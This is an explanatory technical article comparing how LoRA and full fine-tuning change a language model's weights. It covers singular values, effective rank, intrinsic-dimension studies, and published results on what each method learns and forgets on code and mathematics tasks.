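# How LoRA and full fine-tuning change a model's weights differently when benchmark scores match

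## LoRA, full fine-tuning and how to compare their weights

Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on a large, general body of text and trains it further, usually on a much smaller set of examples for one task or subject. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small addition to them. The two methods often end with nearly the same score on the task. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) reports that RoBERTa-base, a small language model, reached 87.45% accuracy with full fine-tuning and 87.39% in a LoRA run when trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. These scores don't show whether training changed both models in the same way. Finding out requires examining their weights and testing what else each model can still do.

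### Two ways to change a weight matrix

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer multiplies a list of numbers x (a vector) by a matrix W0 to give a new vector, W0x. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention module, which carries information between positions in the text, and a feedforward module (often called the "MLP"), which processes each position separately. The attention module has four large matrices, called query, key, value and output, and the feedforward module has two or three more. In Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter Meta model used in much of the research, each query matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

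Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry of a weight matrix a little at each training step. The update, ΔW, is the new matrix minus the old one, and it can be any matrix of the same size.

LoRA restricts the form. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the Microsoft paper that introduced the method, keep W0 fixed and write the tuned matrix as

W = W0 + (α/r)BA

If W0 is an m × n matrix, then B is m × r and A is r × n. The user picks r, the LoRA rank, before training and normally keeps it far below m and n. A maps an input vector x from n numbers to r, and B maps those r numbers to m. The layer multiplies the result by α/r and adds it to W0x. Training changes only A and B.

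B starts as all zeros and A as random numbers, so BA is zero and the tuned model begins as an exact copy of the pretrained one. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each matrix contains the other as a factor. With A random, the first step changes B, and A starts to change once B is no longer zero.

At low rank, LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. A full 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. With r = 16, B and A have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the full count. At r = 256 the share rises to 12.5%. At r = 2048, B and A together have as many entries as the full matrix, but their product still cannot represent every possible update, because it can have at most 2048 independent directions.

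The scaling factor α looks like a detail, but practice varies and the variation matters. Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried and left it there; they divide by r so that a change of rank does not force a new search for the other training settings. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, set α = 2r, which makes the multiplier 2 at every rank, and Shuttleworth and colleagues do the same in their main experiments. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), holds α at 32, so its multiplier falls from 2 at r = 16 to 0.125 at r = 256. Two LoRA runs of equal rank can therefore be rather different procedures. (Notation varies too. Biderman and colleagues write the product as AB, so their A has the shape of everyone else's B.)

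Users also choose which matrices get an adapter, as a trained pair of A and B is usually called. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and froze the feedforward modules, for simplicity and to save parameters. Users now generally adapt all of them. Thinking Machines found that attention-only LoRA at rank 256 did worse than feedforward-only LoRA at rank 128, despite training about as many parameters (0.25 and 0.24 billion on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model). Biderman and colleagues also found that attention-only adapters did worse on code. Results from early attention-only experiments may therefore not apply to LoRA as people now use it.

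### Why people use LoRA

The original motive for LoRA was to save storage. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, takes up 350 GB, and so does every fully fine-tuned version. Hu and colleagues put adapters of rank 4 on its query and value matrices, which produced a file of about 35 MB per task. A hundred adapted versions therefore need roughly 354 GB, including the base model, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies. A single server can also keep many adapters in memory at once and use a different one for each customer, an advantage that Thinking Machines lists first.

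LoRA's other large saving is in training memory. The common Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for each weight it trains, in addition to the weight and its gradient. For full fine-tuning of a seven-billion-parameter model, Biderman and colleagues count 16 bytes per weight, or 112 GB. If LoRA trains an extra 1% of parameters and the frozen weights are stored in a more compact number format, the total drops to 15.12 GB. These figures leave out the intermediate results that a model must also hold while it processes a batch of text, and including them narrows the gap. In actual runs, the same team found that LoRA reduced peak memory by about 40% for small batches and about 15% for large ones.

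The evidence on LoRA's speed is mixed. Thinking Machines calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, because it skips the gradient for the large matrix. Hu and colleagues measured a speedup on GPT-3, from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens (word fragments) per second on each processor. But Biderman and colleagues, using a standard software library, found that LoRA ran about 15% slower than full fine-tuning.

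After training, the user can add (α/r)BA to W0 and store the sum as one matrix, so the adapted model runs as fast as a fully fine-tuned one. This merged matrix has the same shape as the fully fine-tuned matrix, and both started from W0, so a researcher can compare them using the same measurements.

LoRA is useful only if small updates are enough to fine-tune a model. Hu and colleagues conjectured that they are, because earlier work had found that fine-tuning succeeds with surprisingly few free parameters.

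### Singular values, rank and size

Comparing two matrices entry by entry is not very informative, because a matrix's effect on its inputs depends on all its entries together. The standard tool for comparing them is the singular value decomposition, which breaks any matrix into separate actions. Each action takes one direction in the input, maps it to one direction in the output, and scales it by a fixed amount. The directions are called singular vectors, and the scaling amounts are called singular values. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, as are the output directions.

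The matrix M with rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3) maps the vector (0.6, 0.8) to (10, 0) and the vector (−0.8, 0.6) to (0, 5). The two input vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and so are the two outputs. The singular values of M are the lengths of these outputs, 10 and 5. Its input singular vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and its output singular vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any other input is a combination of the two input singular vectors, and M acts on each part separately. M is also the sum of two matrices, one with rows (6, 8) and (0, 0) and the other with rows (0, 0) and (−4, 3), and each of these performs one of the two mappings. Researchers rank singular vectors by singular value, so the high-ranking pair in M is the one with singular value 10.

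The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. M has rank 2. A LoRA update has rank at most r, because BA is a sum of r matrices that each have rank at most 1.

Rank doesn't reflect the relative sizes of the nonzero singular values. If M's were 10 and 0.1, its rank would still be 2, even though one is 100 times the other. Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* (2007) proposed a measure that accounts for these sizes and need not be a whole number. *English (unofficial) translations of posts at kexue.fm* sets out the calculation. Each singular value is divided by the sum of them all to give a share p, and the effective rank is the exponential of the shares' entropy, −Σ p log p. It is 1 when only one singular value is nonzero and rises as the values become more even, reaching n when all n are equal. For M the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, so the effective rank is 1.89. For singular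 values of 10 and 0.1 it is 1.06. Some authors square the singular values before computing the shares, which would give 1.65 for M, so effective ranks from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula.

LoRA's r sets the maximum rank of an update, but the effective rank after training may be much lower. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the effective rank of updates to RoBERTa-base, whose matrices can have rank 768 at most. Full fine-tuning produced updates with an effective rank above 400. LoRA with r = 768 could in principle have matched that, but its effective rank was far lower, above 100 when α was 2r and below 100 when α was fixed at 8.

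Biderman and colleagues use a different estimate, the number of singular vectors needed to account for 90% of a matrix's variance. Each vector's share of the variance is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. In M, the top singular vector accounts for 100/125, or 80%, so M needs both. One pretrained query matrix in Llama-2-7B needs about half of its 4,096 singular vectors.

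The usual measure of a matrix's overall size is the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For M that is √125, about 11.2. The squared singular values also add up to 125, so updates with the same norm can be spread differently across directions. Suppose two updates to a 4096 × 4096 matrix both have Frobenius norm 1. If all 4,096 singular values of the first are equal, each is 1/64. If the second has rank 1, its only nonzero singular value is 1, which makes it 64 times as strong as the first along its strongest direction.

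### Cosine similarity when there are thousands of dimensions

To find out whether fine-tuning kept a pretrained direction or introduced a new one, researchers compare singular vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Singular vectors have length 1, so this is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. A value of −1 means they point in opposite directions, which also counts as a perfect match for singular vectors, because reversing an input vector and its output vector together doesn't change the matrix. The comparison should therefore use the absolute value of the cosine.

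A vector can have a low cosine with every singular vector of a full-rank 4096 × 4096 matrix. The singular vectors form an orthonormal basis, meaning that they all have length 1, are at right angles to each other, and together span the whole space, so every vector is a mixture of them. In two dimensions, a vector is always fairly close to at least one axis, since even a vector halfway between the two has cosine 0.71 with each. In 4096 dimensions, an equal mixture of all the basis vectors has a cosine of only about 0.016 with each.

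In high dimensions it fails. The cosines between a vector of length 1 and the n basis vectors are just its coordinates in that basis, and by Pythagoras their squares add up to 1. The largest square cannot be smaller than the average, which is 1/n, so the largest absolute cosine cannot be smaller than 1/√n. A vector reaches that minimum when it leans equally on every basis vector. For n = 3 the minimum is 0.58. For n = 768 it is 0.036, and for n = 4096 it is 1/64, or about 0.016. Nor does it take a specially built vector to get close to zero. One drawn at random in 4,096 dimensions typically has a best match of only about 0.06. (Shuttleworth and colleagues give the 1/√n result in an appendix without the absolute value. Read literally it is then wrong, since a vector pointing away from every basis vector has only negative cosines, but their figures use absolute cosines and the argument is sound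 for those.)

A tuned matrix can have a singular vector that resembles none of the pretrained matrix's singular vectors, even though those span the entire space. Shuttleworth and colleagues call such vectors intruder dimensions.

### Target-task scores and forgetting

The target task is the one the model is being tuned for, and its score usually comes from a benchmark of held-out questions. For classification, the score is accuracy. For code, Biderman and colleagues use HumanEval, which has 164 short programming problems and counts an answer as correct if the program passes every supplied test. For mathematics, they use the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, which are grade-school word problems. In its supervised experiments, Thinking Machines mostly measures log loss, which grows as the model gives lower probability to the correct next token. Log loss yields smoother curves than counting correct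 answers.

Forgetting is the loss of the pretrained model's ability outside the target task. It can be measured with benchmarks unrelated to the tuning. Biderman and colleagues average a model's accuracy on HellaSwag (choose the most likely continuation of an everyday event), WinoGrande (work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions), and count a fall in that average as forgetting. It can also be measured as a rise in the model's loss on text like that of its original training. Shuttleworth and colleagues use both measures for Llama-2-7B. RoBERTa-base learned to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one, so for that model they compute a close equivalent called pseudo-loss on a sample of its four pretraining datasets.

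The two measures can give different results. Multiple-choice accuracy changes only when the model's top-ranked option changes, while the loss responds to any shift in the probabilities, so mild forgetting may show up only in the loss. The loss can also rise when the model has forgotten nothing, because a model tuned on worked solutions may give too much probability to text that reads like a worked solution. Benchmarks also miss any ability they don't test, so a model could lose most of its French without changing its average on those three tests.

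## Intrinsic dimension and how few parameters fine-tuning needs

The research that led Hu and colleagues to LoRA began with networks trained from scratch. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) asked how many numbers training must be able to adjust for a network to do its task. They introduced the idea with a toy problem in which the first hundred numbers in a list of 1,000 must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to the tenth hundred. Any list that meets these requirements can be changed in 990 independent directions and still meet them. Li and colleagues call the remaining 10 dimensions the intrinsic dimension of the problem. In general, it is D − s, where D is the number of parameters (here 1,000) and s is the dimension of the set of solutions (here 990).

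### Training inside a random slice

In a real network nobody can work out s by algebra, so Li and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension by restricting training. They choose starting weights θ0 and a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and they freeze both. Training changes only a list z of d numbers, and the network's weights are

θ = θ0 + Pz

Since z starts at zero, the network starts at θ0. Each training step can change all D weights, but only in the combinations that P allows, so training stays within a random d-dimensional slice through θ0. Li and colleagues repeat training with larger and larger d until the network performs well enough. In the toy problem, solutions first appeared at d = 10, as expected.

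The method relies on the fact that a random slice of dimension d meets a flat set of solutions of dimension s once d + s reaches D. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random line will almost surely miss another line but hit a plane. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines the intrinsic dimension of a set of solutions as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional slice meets the set with probability 1. For flat sets this equals D − s. For any set of limited extent it equals D, because a lower-dimensional slice always has some chance of missing. A practical version therefore has to accept near-solutions or a probability slightly below 1. The definition depends only on where the solutions lie, not on the route training takes.

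Li and colleagues count a solution as good enough if it reaches 90% of the unrestricted network's score, and the resulting measure is usually written d90. They first tried to find the d at which performance was statistically indistinguishable from the unrestricted network's, but the answers varied widely. When the unrestricted network was very well tuned, d could come close to D. In other cases, the restriction helped the network generalize slightly better, and d dropped sharply.

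d90 was about 750 for a fully connected network with 199,210 weights that classifies handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), and 290 for LeNet, a convolutional network with 44,426 weights. Li and colleagues also compared 20 fully connected networks. Their sizes varied by a factor of 24, but d90 varied by a factor of only 1.33, which means that almost every extra weight only made the solutions more redundant.

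Intrinsic dimension isn't always low, though. Shuffling the labels of the 50,000 training digits, so that the network could only memorize them, raised d90 to 190,000, or 3.8 trained numbers per label. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the experiments established only that d90 was above 500,000 for a network with 1.25 million weights.

### Applying the method to pretrained models

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the same procedure to fine-tuning by setting θ0 to the pretrained weights. RoBERTa-Large has 355 million weights, so for d = 1000 an ordinary random matrix P would take up 1.42 terabytes. To avoid this, they used the Fastfood transform, which Li and colleagues had already tried on ImageNet. It replaces P with a product of simple matrices. One flips signs at random,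 one shuffles the entries, and one multiplies each entry by a random number. A Hadamard matrix (a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s) appears twice in the product and mixes the entries together. The computer never has to store a D × d matrix, and the computation for each projection grows only as D log d.

They also tested a version that takes account of layers, because different layers of a language model specialize in different things. For each layer i the weights become

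θi = θ0,i + λi(Pz)i

where λi is a trained multiplier for that layer. With m layers, m of the d trained numbers go to the multipliers and d − m remain for z. Training can then put more of the change into the layers that matter for the task. (Strictly, the search space is no longer a flat slice, because λi multiplies z, but the count of trained numbers is still d.)

The main experiments used two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, and two tasks. MRPC asks whether two sentences are paraphrases and has about 3,700 training examples. QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing and has about 363,000. For every model and task, Aghajanyan and colleagues ran 100 trainings with d between 10 and 10,000, trying four learning rates each time. The small output layer that turns the model's representation into a yes or no starts from random weights, and they put that inside the d numbers too. These were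 the estimates of d90:

| Model | MRPC, plain | MRPC, with layer multipliers | QQP, plain | QQP, with layer multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

The often-repeated figure of 200 parameters is rounded from 207, the result for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC. That is one trained parameter for every 1.7 million weights in the model, and at 32 bits each, all 207 take up 828 bytes. Aghajanyan and colleagues think the true number is probably lower, because a random projection is a crude way to find a good subspace.

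To find out what makes the dimension small, they pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured d90 every 10,000 steps on six datasets. It fell steadily, although pretraining never used those datasets. The threshold at each checkpoint was 90% of what full fine-tuning achieved from that same checkpoint, so the decline can't be due to later checkpoints reaching a fixed threshold more easily. Easy tasks, such as judging whether a Yelp review is positive, had lower values throughout than ANLI, a difficult set of inference questions.

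Larger models also generally had a lower d90 on MRPC, across eight model families including BART, T5 and XLNet. The evidence for size is weaker than the evidence for longer pretraining, because developers had pretrained these models in different ways and training a controlled series that varied only in size was too expensive. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret both trends in terms of compression. In their view, the more a pretrained model already contains, the shorter the description of what a new task adds.

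Compression also gives a bound on generalization. For a classifier with d trained numbers and N training examples, they show that with high probability

true error ≤ training error + O(√(d/N))

The bound doesn't depend on the total number of weights. For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, √(207/3,700) is 0.24. Replacing d with all 355 million weights would give about 310, which is useless as a bound on an error rate. The O notation omits a constant, so 0.24 is not itself a guarantee. The theorem covers only models trained through the projection. Aghajanyan and colleagues say nobody had yet proved that ordinary gradient descent works in such a low-dimensional space, although in their view experiments seemed to confirm it.

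### From few parameters to low rank

Inspired by these results, Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the update ΔW to each weight matrix has a low "intrinsic rank". They tested this on GPT-3 with ranks from 1 to 64, using MultiNLI, a sentence-inference task, and WikiSQL, which requires turning a question into a database query.

Rank made almost no difference to accuracy. With adapters on the query and value matrices, WikiSQL accuracy was 73.4% at r = 1, 73.8% at r = 8 and 73.5% at r = 64, and results typically varied by about half a point between random seeds. MultiNLI accuracy at the same ranks was 91.3%, 91.6% and 91.4%. Full fine-tuning reached 73.8% on WikiSQL and 89.5% on MultiNLI. The choice of which matrices to adapt mattered more than rank. Adapters on the query matrices alone scored 68.8% on WikiSQL at r = 1 and no more than 70.5% at any rank.

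Hu and colleagues also compared the directions learned in two runs, one with r = 8 and one with r = 64, using the singular vectors of A. Only the top direction overlapped substantially. They concluded that the top directions are the most useful and that the rest may be mostly noise picked up in training, which would explain why r = 1 did so well.

Hu and colleagues also compared a LoRA update with the pretrained weights, W0, of a query matrix in the middle of GPT-3. The Frobenius norm of W0 is 61.95. It is only 0.32 when W0 is restricted to the four directions of a rank-4 update, compared with 21.67 for W0's own top four directions and 0.02 for random ones. The update itself has norm 6.91, more than 21 times W0's norm in the same directions. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest that LoRA amplifies features that the pretrained model had learned but hardly used.

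The results in "LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" are good evidence that a low-rank update can be enough on the tasks tested. They are weaker evidence about the updates that full fine-tuning makes, because every run whose directions Hu and colleagues compared was a LoRA run. Hu and colleagues also didn't expect low rank to work everywhere. They thought retraining the whole model could certainly do better than LoRA with a small r if the target task were in a language the model never saw in pretraining. Biderman and colleagues later found that low-rank LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on code and mathematics.

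### A one-number search with a full-rank result

Intrinsic dimension counts the numbers that training is free to choose. Rank counts the independent directions in the matrix that comes out. The simplest case in which they come apart is a single trained number t and a fixed random matrix R:

ΔW = tR

If training adjusts only one number, which multiplies a fixed 4096 × 4096 matrix of independent random numbers, the search is one-dimensional. But the resulting update has rank 4,096 with probability 1 whenever that number is nonzero, and its effective rank is roughly 3,300. The random projections in the intrinsic-dimension experiments work the same way. Each trained number multiplies a random pattern that covers the whole network, and the update to any one matrix is a sum of these patterns. The 207 numbers trained for RoBERTa-Large could therefore change every weight in the model through full-rank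 updates.

A rank-1 update, however, can have many trained parameters. In GPT-3, rank-1 adapters on the query and value matrices of all 96 layers have 4.7 million.

*RandLoRA* (Albert, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a practical method that trains few parameters but can produce a full-rank update. It sums many products of fixed random low-rank matrices and trains only the factors that scale the rows and columns of those products. With enough products, the sum has full rank. The table compares the options for a single 4096 × 4096 matrix.

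| Form of the update | Trained numbers | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|
| One number times a fixed random matrix | 1 | 4,096 |
| LoRA, r = 1 | 8,192 | 1 |
| LoRA, r = 16 | 131,072 | 16 |
| RandLoRA, random factors of rank 128 | 135,168 | 4,096 |
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |

Albert and colleagues used RandLoRA to test whether LoRA falls short because it trains too few parameters or because its updates have low rank. On CLIP, a model that matches images with text, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning across 22 image-classification datasets, and raising its rank did not close the gap. RandLoRA closed it with about as many trained parameters as LoRA at rank 32. On DinoV2, an image-only model, LoRA was already closer to full fine-tuning. Albert and colleagues conclude that rank was the limit on CLIP. That's plausible but not certain, because the two methods also give the optimizer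 quite different quantities to adjust. If rank alone were the problem, raising LoRA's rank should also have helped more than it did.

So low intrinsic dimension doesn't imply low-rank updates. It may still help explain why LoRA works, because it concerns how many parameters fine-tuning needs. If a few hundred random directions are enough to reach a good solution, then a family of updates with 4.7 million trainable parameters has a good chance of containing one too, even if full fine-tuning would have made high-rank updates. This isn't guaranteed, because LoRA's updates don't form a random subspace.

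### Whether full fine-tuning finds these solutions

A successful run inside a random slice shows that the slice contains a good solution. Full fine-tuning starts from the same weights but can leave the slice, and there is no reason to expect it to finish inside it. Even two successful slices contain different solutions. In their digit experiments, Li and colleagues found that performance varied little with the choice of random projection, so good solutions must be spread very widely.

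If RoBERTa-Large must satisfy only about 207 constraints for MRPC, and the set of solutions is flat, then its weights can move in nearly all of the 355 million directions around a solution without pushing the score below the threshold. Two models can therefore score about the same with very different weights, and a low intrinsic dimension is, if anything, a reason to expect this. Biderman and colleagues measured the updates from full fine-tuning and found ranks 10 to 100 times those of typical LoRA runs.

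The 90% criterion is also looser than it sounds. In published results, RoBERTa-Large scores 90.9% on MRPC after full fine-tuning, so a model that scores 81.8% meets the criterion despite making twice as many mistakes. On the inference task where RoBERTa-base scored almost the same with both methods, any score above 78.7% would meet it. Therefore, 207 is not the number of parameters needed to match full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found that this number can be far larger, in some cases nearly D. MRPC and QQP are also easy by current standards. Both have only two possible answers, so random guessing gets about half of the questions right.

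More recent work has applied the same idea to harder tasks. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics using a method called TinyLoRA, which takes the top singular vectors of each pretrained matrix and trains a few numbers that control how the model recombines them. Many matrices can share the same numbers, so the total can be as low as one. With 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes, the model scored about 91% on GSM8K, roughly the same as with full fine-tuning.

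How impressive this result is depends on the model's score before fine-tuning, which the paper gives as 76% in the text and 88.2% in the results table. If the second figure is right, the model already had more than 90% of the fully tuned score, and d90 would be zero. The average over six mathematics benchmarks is more informative. The model scored 40.3% before fine-tuning, 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, and 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Training 13 parameters was therefore enough to reach 90% of the full fine-tuning score, but it gave only two thirds of the improvement. Training 196 parameters gave 87% of the improvement.

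Those results came from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and training rewards the ones with correct answers. When Morris and colleagues trained the model to imitate written solutions, training 13 parameters gave only 83% on GSM8K and training 120 gave 84%. They estimate that imitation needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform equally well. They hypothesize that imitation forces the model to absorb every detail of the written text, relevant or not, while a reward carries little information besides whether the answer was right.

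Whatever the reason, the difference shows that training can miss a good solution even when one exists within a small set of updates. A measured intrinsic dimension therefore depends on the training method as well as on the model and the task, and it may also depend on the pretraining data. Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models at every level of performance on GSM8K, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have contained similar problems.

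### Dimension measured from gradients

Another approach is to measure the gradients that full fine-tuning computes. At each step, every weight matrix has a gradient of the same shape, which gives the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss fastest. *Gradient Intrinsic Dimensionality Alignment* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many directions these gradients use by calculating their effective rank, which was in some cases more than 100 times LoRA's rank. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) compares a usual adapter rank of 8 with gradient dimensions of up to 300.

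The 300 is consistent with the 207 for RoBERTa-Large because the two numbers measure different things. The 207 is a number of trained parameters that is enough for the whole network to reach a given score, while the 300 counts the directions in which the gradient would change a single matrix during full fine-tuning. Other papers use "intrinsic dimension" differently. *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026) defines it as the smallest LoRA rank that comes within a set tolerance of a target loss, which combines the two ideas. Ed-dib, Datbayev and Aboussalah (2025), in *GeLoRA*, mean the dimension of the model's internal representations of its data, which they argue is a lower limit on the best LoRA rank.

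The gradient measurements weaken one reading of Hu and colleagues' hypothesis, that full fine-tuning makes low-rank changes and LoRA leaves out only the unused directions. They don't refute the more modest claim that a low-rank update is often enough, because some of the many directions in a gradient may reflect only the examples in one batch, and updates in opposing directions can cancel out over thousands of steps.

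Ye and colleagues also tested whether the extra directions are useful. Their method, RaLoRA, splits an adapter into blocks along the diagonal of the matrix. It sets the number of blocks for each layer from that layer's gradient dimension. With 32 blocks of rank 8, a 4096 × 4096 update can reach rank 256 with the same 65,536 trained parameters as ordinary rank-8 LoRA, but the entries outside the blocks stay unchanged. RaLoRA and a version that also moves parameters between layers beat ordinary LoRA by up to 5.23 points on GSM8K and 5.69 on HumanEval. Like the RandLoRA results, these gains suggest that on harder tasks a higher rank can help even when the number of parameters stays the same.

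Effective rank is an incomplete guide to where LoRA needs more capacity because it ignores the size of the gradient. The formula divides every singular value by their sum, so a layer with a tiny gradient can get the same value as a layer whose gradient is a thousand times larger. *LoRA-GA$^2$* (2026) criticizes using effective rank alone and combines it with a measure of how strongly each layer affects the loss. It also collects gradients over several steps, because a single step may not represent the rest of training.

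LoRA's nominal rank, r, is also an unreliable measure of what LoRA does. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping found that trained LoRA updates often have a stable rank much lower than r. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, so singular values of 10 and 5 give 125/100, or 1.25. With r = 8, most of an update's magnitude may lie in one or two directions, which makes it even less like a gradient spread over 300 directions.

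## How much LoRA learns and forgets on code and mathematics

Most of the early evidence for LoRA came from tasks with short answers, such as deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. Biderman and colleagues tested it on harder tasks, training one model to write programs and solve mathematics problems, and measured both what it gained and what it lost elsewhere. Most of their results, but not all, fit the title of their paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Later researchers also dispute how much of the difference in forgetting comes from LoRA itself rather than from the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

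### The training runs

All the experiments start from Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, and cover two kinds of training. In continued pretraining, the model is trained further to predict the next token of raw text, now from a single field. The code data was 20 billion tokens of Python from GitHub. The mathematics data was OpenWebMath, a 14.7-billion-token set of web pages, part of which was used twice to reach 20 billion tokens.

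Instruction fine-tuning trains the model on questions paired with answers and uses far less text. The code dataset, Magicoder-Evol-Instruct-110K, has 73 million tokens. The mathematics dataset, MetaMathQA, has 103 million tokens in 395,000 pairs. Its creators had GPT-3.5 rework problems from the training sets of GSM8K and a second benchmark, MATH. This data is much closer to the test questions than web pages are, so it raises scores much more.

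In each of the four settings, Biderman and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, with adapters on every attention and feedforward matrix. At rank 256 the adapters have about 640 million parameters, nearly a tenth of the model's size. The instruction runs lasted 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs (passes through the data). The pretraining results cover eight training lengths from 0.25 to 20 billion tokens. To give the model at each length a complete learning-rate schedule, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and retrained the last fifth with a falling learning rate.

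The comparison depends heavily on the learning rate. In two-epoch instruction runs, LoRA did best at 5 × 10⁻⁴ on code and 2 × 10⁻⁴ on mathematics, while full fine-tuning did best at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁵. LoRA was also more sensitive to the choice of rate. No other rate in the sweep gave it at least 90% of its best score, whereas full fine-tuning reached that level at two other rates on code and three on mathematics. At rank 256 on code, a scaling factor of α = 512 beat α = 256 and α = 32 at every learning rate.

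The code pretraining runs used the same learning rate, 1 × 10⁻⁵, for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues say they swept learning rates for each method, but for instruction tuning they advise setting LoRA's rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning's. Some of LoRA's shortfall in code pretraining may therefore come from a poorly chosen learning rate.

### What each method learned

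Rank 256 gave the best LoRA result in all four settings.

| Training | Benchmark | Best LoRA score | Best full fine-tuning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | HumanEval | 0.224 (20B tokens) | 0.263 (20B tokens) |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | GSM8K | 0.203 (16B tokens) | 0.293 (20B tokens) |
| Code, instruction tuning | HumanEval | 0.498 (4 epochs) | 0.497 (8 epochs) |
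| Mathematics, instruction tuning | GSM8K | 0.634 (8 epochs) | 0.642 (4 epochs) |

In continued pretraining, LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning, and the gap grew with more data. After 20 billion tokens of code, rank-256 LoRA scored about the same as full fine-tuning had after 4 billion (0.218). In mathematics, it never reached the 0.224 that full fine-tuning scored on GSM8K after 4 billion tokens. Llama-2-7B scores 0.145 before this training, so LoRA's best run improved about two fifths as much as full fine-tuning did. At rank 16, LoRA barely improved, reaching 0.158 after 20 billion tokens of mathematics.

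The mathematics gap is much too large to be chance, at more than five standard errors on 1,319 questions (a standard error is the typical size of chance variation). The code gap is less certain, because HumanEval has only 164 problems and a score near 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.03. Still, full fine-tuning beat every LoRA rank at all eight training lengths. These comparisons weren't independent, because the longer runs continued the shorter ones, but a lead that appears at the first measurement and mostly widens is unlikely to be chance.

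LoRA did better in instruction tuning, provided the rank was high enough. On code, the scores after four epochs were 0.358 at rank 16, 0.417 at rank 64 and 0.498 at rank 256, and only rank 256 matched full fine-tuning. On mathematics, they were 0.580, 0.624 and 0.625, so rank 64 did almost as well as rank 256. Full fine-tuning reached its best mathematics score, 0.641, after two epochs. LoRA's best, 0.634, was within one standard error of that but took eight epochs. By epoch 16, all four mathematics models had got worse, with scores between 0.569 and 0.599.

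Biderman and colleagues suggest that lower ranks are enough for mathematics because English word problems are closer than code to the pretraining data. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenWebMath is also overwhelmingly English and LoRA did badly on it. The amount of text probably matters too, since 16 epochs of MetaMathQA come to only 1.6 billion tokens, the same 103 million repeated.

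### What each method forgot

Forgetting appears here as a fall in average accuracy on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. WinoGrande questions have two options and the others usually have four, so guessing would score about 0.33. The least affected models scored about 0.65. These are the averages at the end of the longest runs:

| Training | r = 16 | r = 64 | r = 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
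| Code, 20B tokens | 0.635 | 0.626 | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| Mathematics, 20B tokens | 0.637 | 0.627 | 0.616 | 0.618 |
| Code instructions, 16 epochs | 0.609 | 0.509 | 0.517 | 0.414 |

On code, full fine-tuning forgot far more than LoRA at any rank. After 16 epochs of training on code instructions, the fully tuned model had lost about three quarters of its margin over random guessing. On mathematics, the two methods were nearly equal. Rank-256 LoRA matched full fine-tuning after pretraining, and after 16 epochs of instruction tuning it scored 0.567, compared with 0.559 for full fine-tuning.

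Raising the rank generally increased both learning and forgetting. In code pretraining, raising it from 16 to 256 increased HumanEval from 0.162 to 0.224 and lowered the general average from 0.635 to 0.617. The pattern wasn't perfect, as rank 64 ended slightly below rank 256 on code instructions.

Longer training also increased forgetting. On code instructions, full fine-tuning's score fell to 0.595 after one epoch. Rank-256 LoRA still scored 0.659 after two epochs, then fell to 0.631 after four and 0.552 after eight. Rank 16 still scored 0.646 after eight epochs, but it never learned to program as well. High-rank LoRA therefore forgets substantially with enough training, though it starts later than full fine-tuning.

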